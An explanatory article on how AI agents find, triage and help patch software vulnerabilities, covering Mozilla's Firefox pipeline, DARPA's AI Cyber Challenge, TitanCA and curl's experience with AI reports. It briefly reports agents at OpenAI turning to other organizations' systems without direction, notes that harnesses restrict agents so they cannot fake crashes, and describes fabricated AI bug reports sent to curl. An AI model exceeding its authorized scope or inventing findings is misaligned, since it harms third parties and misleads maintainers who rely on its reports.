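# Finding and Fixing Software Vulnerabilities with AI: Discovery, Triage, Patching, Deployment and Verification

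## Software vulnerabilities and how they were handled before AI

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to break one of its security guarantees. These guarantees commonly include confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (outsiders cannot change it) and availability (the program keeps working for the people who need it). The official definition, which NVD's *Vulnerabilities* (2022) reproduces for users of the US government's National Vulnerability Database, covers any weakness in code or hardware that harms one of these three when exploited. The usual remedy is to change the code. Sometimes the code correctly follows a faulty specification, and someone has to rewrite the specification or drop the feature.

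Vulnerabilities are the minority of bugs that an attacker can exploit. In a theater cloakroom, for example, a ticket printer that smudges its ink has a bug that slows the line, but everyone still gets the right coat. If the attendant hands a coat to anyone who says a number, without checking the ticket, that is a vulnerability, even before anyone takes advantage of it. A visitor exploits it by giving someone else's number and leaving with that person's coat.

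Turning a vulnerability into a working exploit can take more effort than finding the vulnerability. An input that crashes a program may be useless to an attacker, and an attack that succeeds on a test machine may fail on a well-defended one. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) illustrates the gap with prices. In 2024 the exploit broker Crowdfense reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone zero-day (a vulnerability with no patch yet). Google's reward program, which pays outsiders who report flaws in its products, spent a little over $17 million in all of 2025. Crowdfense was buying exclusive, reliable access, while Google needed only enough evidence to write a fix.

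A candidate takes the least effort to produce of the findings in this range. It is a possible vulnerability that a person or tool has reported but nobody has checked. It becomes a confirmed vulnerability once a reviewer has reproduced it and judged it to be a real security flaw. Pesoli and colleagues complain that people call all of these findings "bugs" in public debate. Their complaint is fair, because a headline count of flaws means little unless readers know which kind it includes.

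### How people searched for flaws

The oldest method of finding vulnerabilities is manual review, in which a researcher reads the source code, or takes apart the compiled program, and looks for places where the programmer trusted something that an outsider controls. Static analysis tools automate part of the reading by scanning the code without running it and flagging patterns that often cause errors, though much of the flagged code turns out to be harmless.

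Fuzzing means running a program on vast numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. The fuzzer AFL popularized a version that keeps any input that reaches a new part of the code and mutates it further. Memory errors often don't crash the program, so testers combine fuzzing with a memory-error detector, or "sanitizer", which adds checks that halt the program when it accesses memory it shouldn't. In a bug bounty, a company pays outside researchers for valid reports, however they found the flaw.

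These tools made some kinds of flaw much easier to find, chiefly those that cause a crash or a failed check. A fuzzer would have missed the cloakroom flaw, because nothing crashes when a coat goes to the wrong person. Human experts still had to find flaws of that sort and judge whether a crash mattered.

### The life of one flaw

Suppose a free software library that opens image files has a flaw, and thousands of other programs contain that library. CERT/CC, the coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled such cases for decades. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes what happens and who acts.

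A finder discovers the flaw. A reporter, usually the same person, writes it up and sends it privately to the vendor. For an open-source library, the "vendor" is a maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer. If the maintainer does not answer, or if the flaw affects many companies, the reporter can bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The maintainer then validates the report, ideally by running a reproducer (an input or small program that triggers the flaw every time), and decides how urgent it is relative to the rest of the queue.

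Next the maintainer writes and tests a patch, and the reporter confirms that it works. The maintainer releases the patched version, known as the upstream fix, and publishes an advisory. If the software is a library, every company whose product contains it then has to take the new version or backport the fix, which means copying it into an older version that the company still supports. The company then ships its own update.

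In the last phase, the deployer, who may be a hospital's system administrator or the owner of a phone, installs the update. Until then, the user is as exposed as before. CERT/CC's table of roles gives only the deployer a task in this phase. Deployment has always been slow. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites a finding that a patch for desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines in large organizations.

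### Coordinated disclosure and the CVE catalogue

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between publishing a flaw immediately, which helps attackers exploit it before a fix exists, and never publishing it, which lets the vendor leave it unfixed. The reporter tells the maintainer privately, then publishes the details after a fix is available or after a set period, commonly 90 days.

Disclosure deadlines vary. From 2021, Project Zero, Google's team for finding vulnerabilities, gave vendors 90 days to produce a patch and users another 30 to install it before publishing the details. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the AI company's program for securing critical software, describes a convention of waiting 90 days, or about 45 days after the patch if the patch arrives early. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to vendors, allows 120 days. When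 attackers are already using a flaw, Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows only seven days. Project Zero has granted only five extensions in 12 years, including for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors.

Vendors have mostly fixed vulnerabilities close to the disclosure deadline. In a sample of 1,417 Zero Day Initiative advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time to fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. Vendors seem to pace their work to the deadline, although a well-staffed one can go faster. Google's Chrome team had a median of 50 days for outside reports from 2020 to 2023.

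All these people use a CVE identifier, such as CVE-2014-0160 for the "Heartbleed" flaw, to make clear that they are discussing the same flaw. David Mann and Steven Christey of the MITRE Corporation proposed the catalogue of these identifiers in January 1999, according to the CVE Program's *History*, and it opened that September with 321 entries. Organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities, many of them software vendors, assign the identifiers. Their number grew from 24 in 2016 to more than 460 by 2025, SecurityWeek's *CISA* (2025) reported. The catalogue held over 240,000 records in October 2024, according to MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity* (2024). MITRE runs the catalogue with sponsorship from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA.

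A CVE record shows that somebody found a flaw and published it, so the number of records is a poor measure of how many flaws exist. It is also an imperfect measure of how many have been fixed, because maintainers sometimes fix a vulnerability without issuing an advisory.

### What the customs took for granted

Keeping a vulnerability secret for 90 days while the vendor fixes it makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find it in that time. Lbath and colleagues identify this scarcity of discovery as the premise of coordinated disclosure. They cite an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year, or roughly 1.4% in any 90 days if rediscoveries are spread evenly. The estimate comes from flaws that their owners were deliberately hiding, so it may not apply to every kind of vulnerability, but it shows why waiting for the vendor seemed safe.

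The other half of the assumption, that maintainers and users could keep up with the flaws being found, was weaker even before AI. Vendors fixed 93% of the 376 flaws that Project Zero's experts reported between 2019 and 2021. Syzbot, an automated system that fuzzes the Linux kernel and sends its findings to the developers, filed 8,387 reports between 2019 and 2023, and developers fixed 26% of them within 90 days. Volume does not explain the whole difference, since OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that open-source projects build into their own routine, reported nearly 24,000 bugs, and the projects fixed 71% of them within 90 days. The programs also differ in what they report and how serious it is. Still, syzbot was an early warning that many automated reports can go unfixed when developers have not arranged to receive them.

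Users also had less time to install a patch before attacks began. The security firm Mandiant put the average time from a patch to the first observed attack at 63 days in 2018 and 2019, and at 5 days in 2023. The customary ways of handling vulnerabilities were therefore under strain before AI systems began finding vulnerabilities in real software.

### How AI overturned the assumption

In 2024, language models mostly did single steps in a process that people had designed, such as writing the small test programs that a fuzzer needs. The first agents that could plan a whole search appeared the same year, including Google's Big Sleep, which reported previously unknown flaws in real software. Entrants to the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US defense research agency DARPA ran in 2024 and 2025, built systems that could find and patch flaws in open-source code.

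Results in 2025 were very uneven. Around June, companies on the bug-bounty platform HackerOne had judged 72% of 886 closed reports from the AI agent XBOW to be genuine. Over the same year, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, could confirm only about 5% of the reports they received, and their lead maintainer complained about the number of invalid ones. By October, according to Lbath and colleagues, agents had carried out every step from finding a vulnerability to checking its patch without human help. Google's CodeMender had also contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by then.

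The quality of ordinary reports improved early in 2026. Josh Aas of the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, wrote in ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) that a project receiving AI reports in 2025 could expect mostly "slop". In 2026, he wrote, it could expect most of them to describe a real bug, even if the stated severity was wrong. Curl's maintainer described the same change.

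In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, almost always without human intervention. The company restricted access to selected partners. By late May, Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand such vulnerabilities, and that progress was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching vulnerabilities rather than by finding them.

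It also stopped being rare for different people to find the same vulnerability independently. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language used across much of the web, within six weeks, and attackers were trying to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero reports that the team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in software where it once found a few a year.

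Disclosure deadlines have begun to shorten in response. On November 13, Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) announced a policy under which Project Zero publishes every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Vendors had warned that a sudden cut would expose users while companies were still speeding up their repairs. They also said it might cause Project Zero's reports to be handled before more serious ones, or lead some vendors to stop trying to meet the deadline. On November 16, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set a deadline of 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from January 1, 2027.

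The two organizations disagree about how useful secrecy still is after a patch is released. Silvanovich has dropped the extra 30 days after a patch, arguing that attackers can now work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. Anthropic will still withhold full technical details for 30 days after a patch, down from 45. They also disagree about basing deadlines on severity. Silvanovich rejects this, arguing that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not whether an attacker will find it. Public records cannot yet resolve the dispute. Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first listed attack has not shortened, staying at two to five days since 2022. For now, the case for shorter windows rests more on rediscovery and on demonstrations of what models can do than on a measured change in attacks.

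The defender's work on a flaw has five stages. Discovery produces candidates. Triage separates the real flaws from the false ones and ranks them by urgency. Patching produces the fix, deployment gets it onto users' machines, and verification confirms that the flaw is gone. CERT/CC's scheme has no separate verification phase and leaves the reporter to confirm the fix during remediation. Verification deserves its own stage because fixes can be incomplete. In one study of 4,080 security fixes, cited by Lbath and colleagues, about 7% failed to remove the vulnerability completely.

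## How AI systems search code for flaws

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To search a program for vulnerabilities, it needs a harness, which is software that gives the model code, tools and a machine for running tests, and collects the model's findings. A model that works this way and chooses its own next step is usually called an agent.

Most published systems follow roughly the same steps. A person or a program first chooses which code to examine. The model reads that code and looks for a possible flaw, such as a function that uses a number from untrusted input without checking it. The model then writes a test meant to trigger the flaw, and the harness runs it. If the test doesn't trigger the flaw, the model revises the test or abandons the candidate. The harness keeps the candidates that reproduce, compares them with flaws already recorded, and passes the new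 ones on for triage.

### Mozilla's pipeline

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, describes such a system in unusual detail in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. In earlier years, it had asked models such as GPT-4 to read high-risk code and point out vulnerabilities. Mozilla says the results showed some promise, but the method produced too many false alarms to use on a large scale.

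Anthropic's researchers first tested Claude Opus 4.6 on old Firefox flaws, and it reproduced many of them. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, the researchers then had it look for new ones, according to CyberInsider's *Claude AI finds 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks of testing*. SC Media's *Mozilla fixes 22 Firefox vulnerabilities discovered by Anthropic's Claude AI* reports that the model found the first new flaw within 20 minutes. Over a couple of weeks, the researchers scanned almost 6,000 C++ files (TechRadar, *Anthropic says it found a heap of Firefox security flaws*) and sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla gave CVE identifiers to 22 of the flaws, 14 of them high-severity, and fixed them in Firefox 148, released on February 24, 2026.

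Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* notes that Anthropic's reports came with reproducible tests, so Mozilla's engineers could check them quickly. Mozilla told Anthropic to send further findings in bulk, without checking each one by hand first. Mozilla still had to pull in several engineering teams. "We did mobilize as sort of an incident response," Brian Grinstead of Mozilla said in Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

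Mozilla then built its own harness on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. This was convenient because a fuzzing operation already has browser builds that report memory errors and machines on which to crash them. In small first experiments, engineers had Opus 4.6 look for ways out of the sandbox, the restricted process in which Firefox handles web page content. They watched the agent work and adjusted its instructions. Once this went well, they ran many jobs in parallel on temporary virtual machines. Each job looked for flaws in one target file and wrote its findings to shared storage.

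Agents seem to start with the target file but read beyond it. Mozilla has made public a 15-year-old error in how the browser handles form captions. The error depended on unusual conditions in distant parts of the browser, so an agent that read only one file would probably have missed it.

Mozilla uses human judgment and automated signals to choose which files and functions to search. It also plans to have the system scan each code change as engineers add it. On the autonomy scale that Lbath and colleagues use, an agent that completes a search on a given target without help is one level below the top, and Mozilla's unattended jobs appear to fit there. Agents at the top level also choose their own targets. The evidence for that level comes from unintended incidents, such as one in July 2026 when agents under evaluation at OpenAI turned to other organizations' systems without human direction.

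The later parts of the pipeline remove duplicates of known issues, track and triage the remaining bugs, and follow each fix to release. Mozilla thinks other projects may be able to reuse a harness, but that each project will have to build these later parts itself because they depend on that project's code, tools and procedures. Mozilla revised its version many times, with constant feedback from the engineers receiving the bugs.

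Mozilla had already found serious bugs with publicly available models when it gained access to Claude Mythos Preview. Because its pipeline was in place, it could easily switch to the new model right away. In Mozilla's experience, a more capable model is better at spotting possible flaws, writing tests that demonstrate them, and explaining what they could lead to.

### Why running a test reduced false alarms

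A model can write a plausible description of a flaw in seconds, but a maintainer may need a long time to show that the description is wrong. This imbalance made AI reports such a burden in 2025. When an agent must make the browser fail before it can report anything, a mistaken suspicion usually wastes some computing time, but no engineer has to read it.

The test result also doesn't depend on how convincingly the model writes, because a memory-error detector either halts the program or doesn't. The old kind of report was a claim that a program might not be checking its input, whereas the new kind includes a bad input that the program accepted.

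As with fuzzing, this works best for failures that a machine can detect, such as memory errors. To test for a flaw like the one in the cloakroom, a person or the model must first specify what the software should not allow.

The harness also has to limit what the agent may do to get its result, because an agent that could edit any part of Firefox could easily make it crash without having found a flaw. When the agent is looking for a way out of the sandbox, Mozilla lets it change only the browser source code that runs inside the sandbox. These tests assume that an attacker has already taken over the sandboxed process through another flaw and so could make the same changes.

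Other systems add more checks before the test. *OpenAnt* (2026) describes an open-source pipeline that first breaks a program into units and keeps only those that outside input can reach. A model then checks each candidate flaw against what an attacker with limited access could do, and the system builds a test environment for the candidates that pass. *Antiproof* (2026) instead uses models to write and refine detectors that can scan many projects cheaply, and programs that automatically check whether each match is real.

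People still have to review the results of automatic checks. Antiproof produced 510 demonstrations of apparent flaws in 50 widely used projects, but its developers had time to select only 100 for manual review and disclosure. Those 100 had led to 12 CVEs when the developers wrote their paper, and the other 410 were still candidates.

### What the search found in Firefox

Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs that Mozilla found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 security bugs across all its April 2026 releases, compared with roughly 20 to 30 a month during 2025 and 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026.

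| Origin of the security bugs fixed in April 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Mozilla's pipeline with other models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Total | 423 |

Mozilla says only that the last three origins each account for roughly a third of 111 bugs. By that estimate, its AI pipeline accounted for about 345 of the 423 bugs, or four in five. Some of the 41 outside reports may also have come from AI tools.

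Between the count of 22 with Opus 4.6 and the count of 271 with Mythos Preview, Mozilla also built a new harness and ran it on many machines, so the rise does not measure the difference between the models alone. The two figures also count different things. The 22 are flaws that received CVE identifiers, out of 112 reports, while the 271 are individual bugs. Mozilla groups the bugs it finds internally under shared CVE identifiers, and three of these covered 316 bugs in Firefox 150.

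Mozilla rates a bug high severity if normal behavior, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it and it produces dangerous symptoms, such as a memory error. Mozilla generally does not build an exploit to test whether an attacker could use the bug, preferring to spend the effort on finding and fixing more bugs. A single high-rated bug is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because an attacker must still get through other layers of defense. The low rating covers bugs that are annoying but far from harming users, such as a crash that exposes nothing. Some of the 11 low-rated bugs would not count as vulnerabilities under a strict definition.

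Several of the published bugs had survived years of other testing, including one that was 20 years old. Fuzzers had missed another, in the table layout code, for years, even though a very small test file could trigger it. Mozilla also says that fuzzing is known to be poor at finding sandbox escapes, and that AI analysis covers this area much more thoroughly.

The agents failed to escape the sandbox by altering JavaScript prototypes, which several human researchers had done in recent years. Prototypes are shared templates from which objects inherit behavior in JavaScript, the language of web pages and much of Firefox's interface. Anyone who can alter a prototype can change how many other objects behave. Mozilla decided to freeze the prototypes by default, so that code could no longer alter them, rather than repair each weak spot separately.

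Mozilla's engineers saw in the harness logs that the agents had tried this route many times and that the frozen prototypes had stopped them. This single design change had protected places that nobody had examined one by one. The engineers found seeing this more rewarding than fixing more bugs. The logs are also useful evidence because a list of confirmed flaws would have left out these failed attempts.

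### The AI Cyber Challenge

Nobody knows how many flaws Firefox contained, so Mozilla's counts cannot show what share the agents found. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge could measure that share because its organizers planted most of the flaws. An earlier DARPA contest, held from 2014 to 2016, used simplified programs on an artificial computer system. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, describes the newer contest as a move to real open-source software. It says the competing systems had no internet access except to approved AI models and other necessary resources.

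In the semifinal, nearly 40 systems examined altered versions of five projects, including the Linux kernel and the database engine SQLite. DARPA (2024) announced that the systems together found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. They also found one bug in SQLite that the organizers had not planted.

Seven teams reached the final in 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on AI models. Some tasks required searching a whole project. In others, the system had to determine whether a recent code change had introduced a flaw. To score for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that triggered it. Patching counted three times as much as finding, according to DARPA (2025), and some scores fell as time passed. Teams also lost points if too many of their submissions were wrong.

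The finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified, but it is the share of all 63 planted flaws. The teams patched 80% of the 54 they found. Running the systems cost an average of about $152 per task, not including the cost of building them.

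In these percentages, a flaw counts as found if any team's system found it, so a user with a single system should expect less than 86%. The semifinal and the final also used different software and different flaws, so the rise cannot be attributed entirely to better AI.

Ordinary fuzzing would have done quite well on the same test. In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Cen Zhang, Younggi Park and colleagues (2026) ran a standard parallel fuzzer on the final's 63 flaws and found 34. They gave it favorable conditions by pointing it at the test programs through which each flaw was reachable and combining the results of three runs. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C code but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow stricter formats and failures are harder for a fuzzer to detect.

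The teams' systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that this fuzzer missed, and 14 of the 22 were in Java. Cen Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the advantage to language models. A fuzzer that mutates inputs at random rarely produces a valid PDF or a correctly compressed file, while a model can read the source code, work out the format and write a program that generates valid inputs. Models also did well when they had a hint about where to look, as 15 of the 22 flaws were in tasks that supplied a recent change to the code. This supports Mozilla's plan to scan changes as they arrive, although most changes in a real project contain no flaw, and the contest does not show how many false alarms scanning them would cause.

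Both methods missed some flaws. Two of them required the system to carry data through several steps of encryption or encoding, and the models' errors accumulated along the way. In a PDF library, an easily triggered delay kept stopping the fuzzers before they could reach deeper flaws.

The systems also lost real findings through faults in their pipelines. One flaw in systemd, a program that manages services on Linux, caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that ran each test once discarded the correct finding. In another project, one long function contained five separate memory errors, and systems that removed duplicates too aggressively treated them as one flaw. These filters exist to spare people useless reports, but a badly tuned one hides real flaws without leaving any sign.

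Reliability affected the ranking more than skill at finding flaws. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up, Trail of Bits, largely because its system kept working throughout. Trail of Bits and third-placed Theori were competitive early on but then stalled, probably because of a single large project, Wireshark, whose compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk space. Trail of Bits had avoided the most expensive reasoning models, believing that mid-tier models would be good enough if engineers divided the problem well. The final score can't show whether it was right.

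Each of the seven systems found at least one flaw that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 such flaws when it announced the results, and Cen Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 across ten projects.

### TitanCA

TitanCA, a project of Singapore Management University and the Singaporean government's technology agency, relies on models to judge code without running it. The system examines each function that a programmer has changed and passes it through up to four modules (Ting Zhang, Yikun Li and colleagues, *TitanCA*, 2026).

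1. The matcher compares the function with a database of known vulnerable functions, and a model checks whether any resemblance is more than superficial. A confirmed match goes straight to the output.
2. The filter handles everything else. Its model has learned from pairs of sound and misleading explanations, and it flags a function only if its confidence passes an adjustable threshold.
3. The inspector holds a mock trial. One agent argues that the code is vulnerable, another defends it as its author, a third summarizes the dispute, and a fourth gives the verdict.
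4. The adapter learns from false alarms in a particular organization and retrains the detection models on them. TitanCA's searches of open-source software do not use this module.

The team first ran the filter and the inspector side by side, which wasted money because each trial takes several calls to a model. Running the cheap step first cut the cost per function substantially.

TitanCA needs another check after its filter because most of the functions the filter flags are probably safe. The developers reduced the share of safe functions that the filter wrongly flags from 28% to 20%, while it still caught over 77% of the vulnerable ones. If these rates held for 1,000 safe functions and 100 vulnerable ones, the filter would flag 200 safe functions and about 77 vulnerable ones, so only about 28% of its alarms would be real. Vulnerable functions are probably much rarer in ordinary code, which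 would make that share even lower.

Ting Zhang and colleagues argue that false alarms do more damage in practice than missed flaws, because developers who receive too many will start to ignore the tool. They therefore judge their system by a score called F0.3. Like the more common F1, it combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of the flaws present that a search finds), but it gives precision much more weight:

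F0.3 = 1.09 × precision × recall / (0.09 × precision + recall)

A tool with 90% precision and 30% recall has the same F1 score, 0.45, as a tool with 30% precision and 90% recall. On F0.3, which favors precision, the first scores 0.77 and the second 0.32. F0.3 is a reasonable choice for a tool that interrupts programmers all day, but a poor one for a team that wants to be sure a critical library is clean, since that depends on recall.

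By March 2026, TitanCA had analyzed code from more than 127,000 repositories and found 203 vulnerabilities that developers confirmed and fixed, 118 of which had CVE identifiers. The yield was low, at about one confirmed flaw per 626 repositories, which may reflect both strict filtering and the limits of examining one function at a time. Flaws that arise from interactions between functions are hard to find this way. The project's second phase, which began in March, looks beyond single functions. The article doesn't give the number of reports that developers rejected, so its results can't be compared with those of systems that run tests.

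Ting Zhang and colleagues conclude that a group of specialized agents will consistently outperform a single general model. Their evidence is that one model they trained to do the whole job produced an unmanageable number of false alarms. At Mozilla, however, each new general-purpose model improved the entire pipeline, which suggests a less sweeping conclusion. The two teams used different models and, more importantly, Mozilla's could run the code.

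### What kinds of flaws AI finds

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compared vulnerabilities likely discovered by AI with other published vulnerabilities. Half of the likely AI discoveries allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on the victim's machine from elsewhere. Only 26% of the other vulnerabilities did, according to Mascellino (2026) in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*.

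Google also rated the risk of each flaw on its own scale. It rated 58% of the AI discoveries medium and 39% low, compared with 28% medium and 69% low for the rest. AI discoveries were thus much less likely to be rated low, but only about 3% of each group was rated higher than medium, so there is no evidence here that AI discoveries were more likely to be among the most dangerous flaws. A Google analyst told Greig (2026), in *Google*, that the company reserves its high rating for flaws that attackers could exploit reliably, with direct and notable effects and no major obstacle.

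Google attributes the pattern largely to where researchers send their agents. Researchers tend to choose important infrastructure and the boundaries that protect sensitive privileges, where any flaw is likely to be serious.

The public data also have gaps. Markovic (2026) notes in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that CVE records have no standard label for AI discoveries, and that cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting an identifier. Lbath and colleagues found 2,290 records from the first ten months of 2026 that named an AI system as the finder, under 3% of the total. They treat this count as a minimum.

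Their comparison supports Google's explanation. They compared these records with others from the same issuers, which removes some of the effect of choosing important targets. The apparent difference in severity then largely disappeared, with about the same share of each group rated critical or high. However, the two analyses use different rating scales, and neither can account for AI discoveries that nobody has labeled as such.

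Attackers have already used at least one flaw that an AI agent discovered. Hacktron AI's agent found it in BeyondTrust's remote access and support software. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication and five more groups within seven days. Google calls such cases an early indicator but does not yet claim a trend. It saw attackers use about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities published in the first eight months of 2026.

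## Triage: deciding which findings are real and which matter

In triage, a reviewer reproduces the flaw, decides whether it lets an attacker cross a security boundary, looks for earlier reports of it, rates its severity, writes a report and hands it to the maintainer. The order varies a little. For example, Anthropic and the outside firms that check its findings in open-source software rate severity right after reproducing a flaw, then look for an existing fix.

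Reproducing a flaw has become easier. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, says reports now often include a good reproducer, which used to be complicated for reporters to write. If a report lacks one, the maintainers have to write it themselves, because they also need it to test the fix.

Deciding whether a bug crosses a security boundary is harder, because the answer depends on what the software is supposed to do. If curl's documentation already warns that a function behaves oddly, that behavior probably isn't a vulnerability. An attacker may also be unable to reach the faulty code. In September 2025, a researcher reported a real error in an old curl login feature, but the feature was so broken that nobody could have triggered the flaw. The curl team removed the feature and issued no CVE.

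People can disagree about whether a bug is a vulnerability. Stenberg describes a case in which curl could wrongly accept a website's security certificate if the site's name began with a dot. The internet's naming system forbids such names, so an attacker would already need privileges on the victim's side to make one work. Curl's developers fixed the bug in December 2025 but did not consider it a vulnerability. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which asked the project three times to explain its decision before agreeing with it in June 2026. Stenberg resists issuing CVEs for such unlikely risks because curl has roughly 30 billion installations, and each CVE creates work for security teams around the world.

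Reviewers rate severity by weighing the worst outcome against the conditions an attack would need. In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic reported a curl flaw that could, at worst, let a malicious server run its own code on a machine uploading data to it. The attacker would need an upload of about the right size and detailed knowledge of the victim's system, and a failed attempt would most likely just crash the program. The curl team therefore rated the flaw high rather than critical. It was only the third high-severity flaw in curl since 2021, and the team brought its next release forward by two weeks.

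The last steps are to write and submit the report. Stenberg asks reporters to begin with a few sentences in their own words that explain the problem and the harm it could do. He argues that a reporter who can't write them doesn't yet understand the flaw. He also wants a reproducer, a suggested patch and the earliest affected version. Anyone with several findings should ask the project how it wants to receive them.

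### Three questions behind one accuracy figure

An "accuracy" figure for AI findings can measure the share that are real bugs, the share that are vulnerabilities, or the share that are as serious as the model said. These three figures can be very different.

In May 2026, Anthropic published results for 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical severity. Six outside security firms checked nearly all of them, and Anthropic checked the rest. The reviewers judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical.

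By these figures, the model overrated the severity of 493 real flaws and reported another 165 that did not exist. A maintainer deciding whether to open a report should look at the share of findings that were real (90.6%), while a manager deciding how many engineers to pull off other work should look at the share that were also as severe as the model rated them (62.4%).

The sample cannot show how often the model underrates a flaw, because it contains only findings that the model rated high or critical. Mythos Preview rated almost 17,000 other findings medium or low. Any serious flaws among them could wait a long time for review, since Anthropic prioritizes findings with higher ratings.

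Anthropic also used the sample to estimate that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 findings then rated high or critical would keep that rating. The estimate applies the sample's 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings, so it holds only if the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones. Anthropic does not describe the 1,752 checked findings as a random sample.

### What the dashboard's 94.2% includes

Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard shows a higher true-positive rate. By November 2, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2%. The dashboard covers findings of every severity, while the May sample covered only those the model had rated high or critical, so the higher rate should not be read as an improvement on May's 90.6%.

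The 94.2% also includes two kinds of real bug that do not lead to a new fix. Duplicates have already been reported. "Won't fix" bugs are ones the maintainer is unlikely to repair, perhaps because they affect code that outsiders can't normally reach or fall outside the threats the project tries to defend against.

Anthropic includes them because the outside firm gives its verdict before the maintainer sees the report, and only the maintainer can say whether the project will fix the bug. Anthropic also says that its reviewers sometimes make mistakes, and that the number of patches is a more reliable, though slow, measure of impact.

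Counting duplicates is reasonable for measuring how often the model is right about the code, but the rate then overstates how many new vulnerabilities the model has found. The rate also includes bugs outside a project's threat model, so it is closer to a measure of how often findings are real bugs than of how often they are vulnerabilities.

Most of the findings in one batch of reports to curl were real, but few were vulnerabilities. In late October 2026, curl joined OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects that sign up. On November 5, the project received 45 claimed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts: five vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three reports of things that weren't bugs, and one report that was completely wrong. That last report recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it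 warned about.

| | Anthropic's May 2026 sample | OSS-Scanner reports to curl |
|---|---|---|
| Findings checked | 1,752 | 45 |
| Severity according to the AI | High or critical | 44 low, 1 medium |
| Who judged them | Mostly outside firms | curl's maintainers |
| Real flaw of any kind | 90.6% | 91% |
| Vulnerability | Not given separately | 11% |
| Severity upheld | 62.4% | 9% |

One could truthfully call the curl batch 91% accurate or 11% accurate. But the 11% figure should not be applied to Anthropic's other findings. Almost all the curl findings were rated low severity, so they were already close to the line between a bug and a vulnerability. Curl had also recently raised its requirements for calling something a low-severity vulnerability, and years of testing have removed many of its easier-to-find flaws.

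Two earlier reviews of curl had similar results. In May 2026 a scan with Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team spent several hours on them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Of the other four, three described behavior already covered in curl's documentation and one was an ordinary bug. In June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, presumably using OpenAI's models, produced a list of 22 issues. At the time of Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, the project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

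Stenberg concludes that the OSS-Scanner reports were of high quality but far too often labeled bugs as vulnerabilities. He does not think this weakness is unique to AI, since human reporters also struggle to tell the two apart and to rate severity.

### How curl's reports changed

Curl's bug bounty, which began in April 2019, led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000, according to Stenberg. For years, more than 15% of submissions were real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 that share fell below 5%.

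AI fabricated many of the bad reports. Stenberg (2026) analyzes one in the slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. The report attributed a crash that never happened to a function that did not exist, and it quoted an invented debugging session.

Good AI reports also arrived in the same period. In the autumn of 2025, two researchers sent curl 809 possible issues found with the AI tools ZeroPath and Aisle. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, says that about 15% led to fixes, most of them for ordinary bugs. The researchers worked with the maintainers and stayed available for questions. The trouble in 2025 therefore came partly from how people used AI, since some submitted its output for money without checking it.

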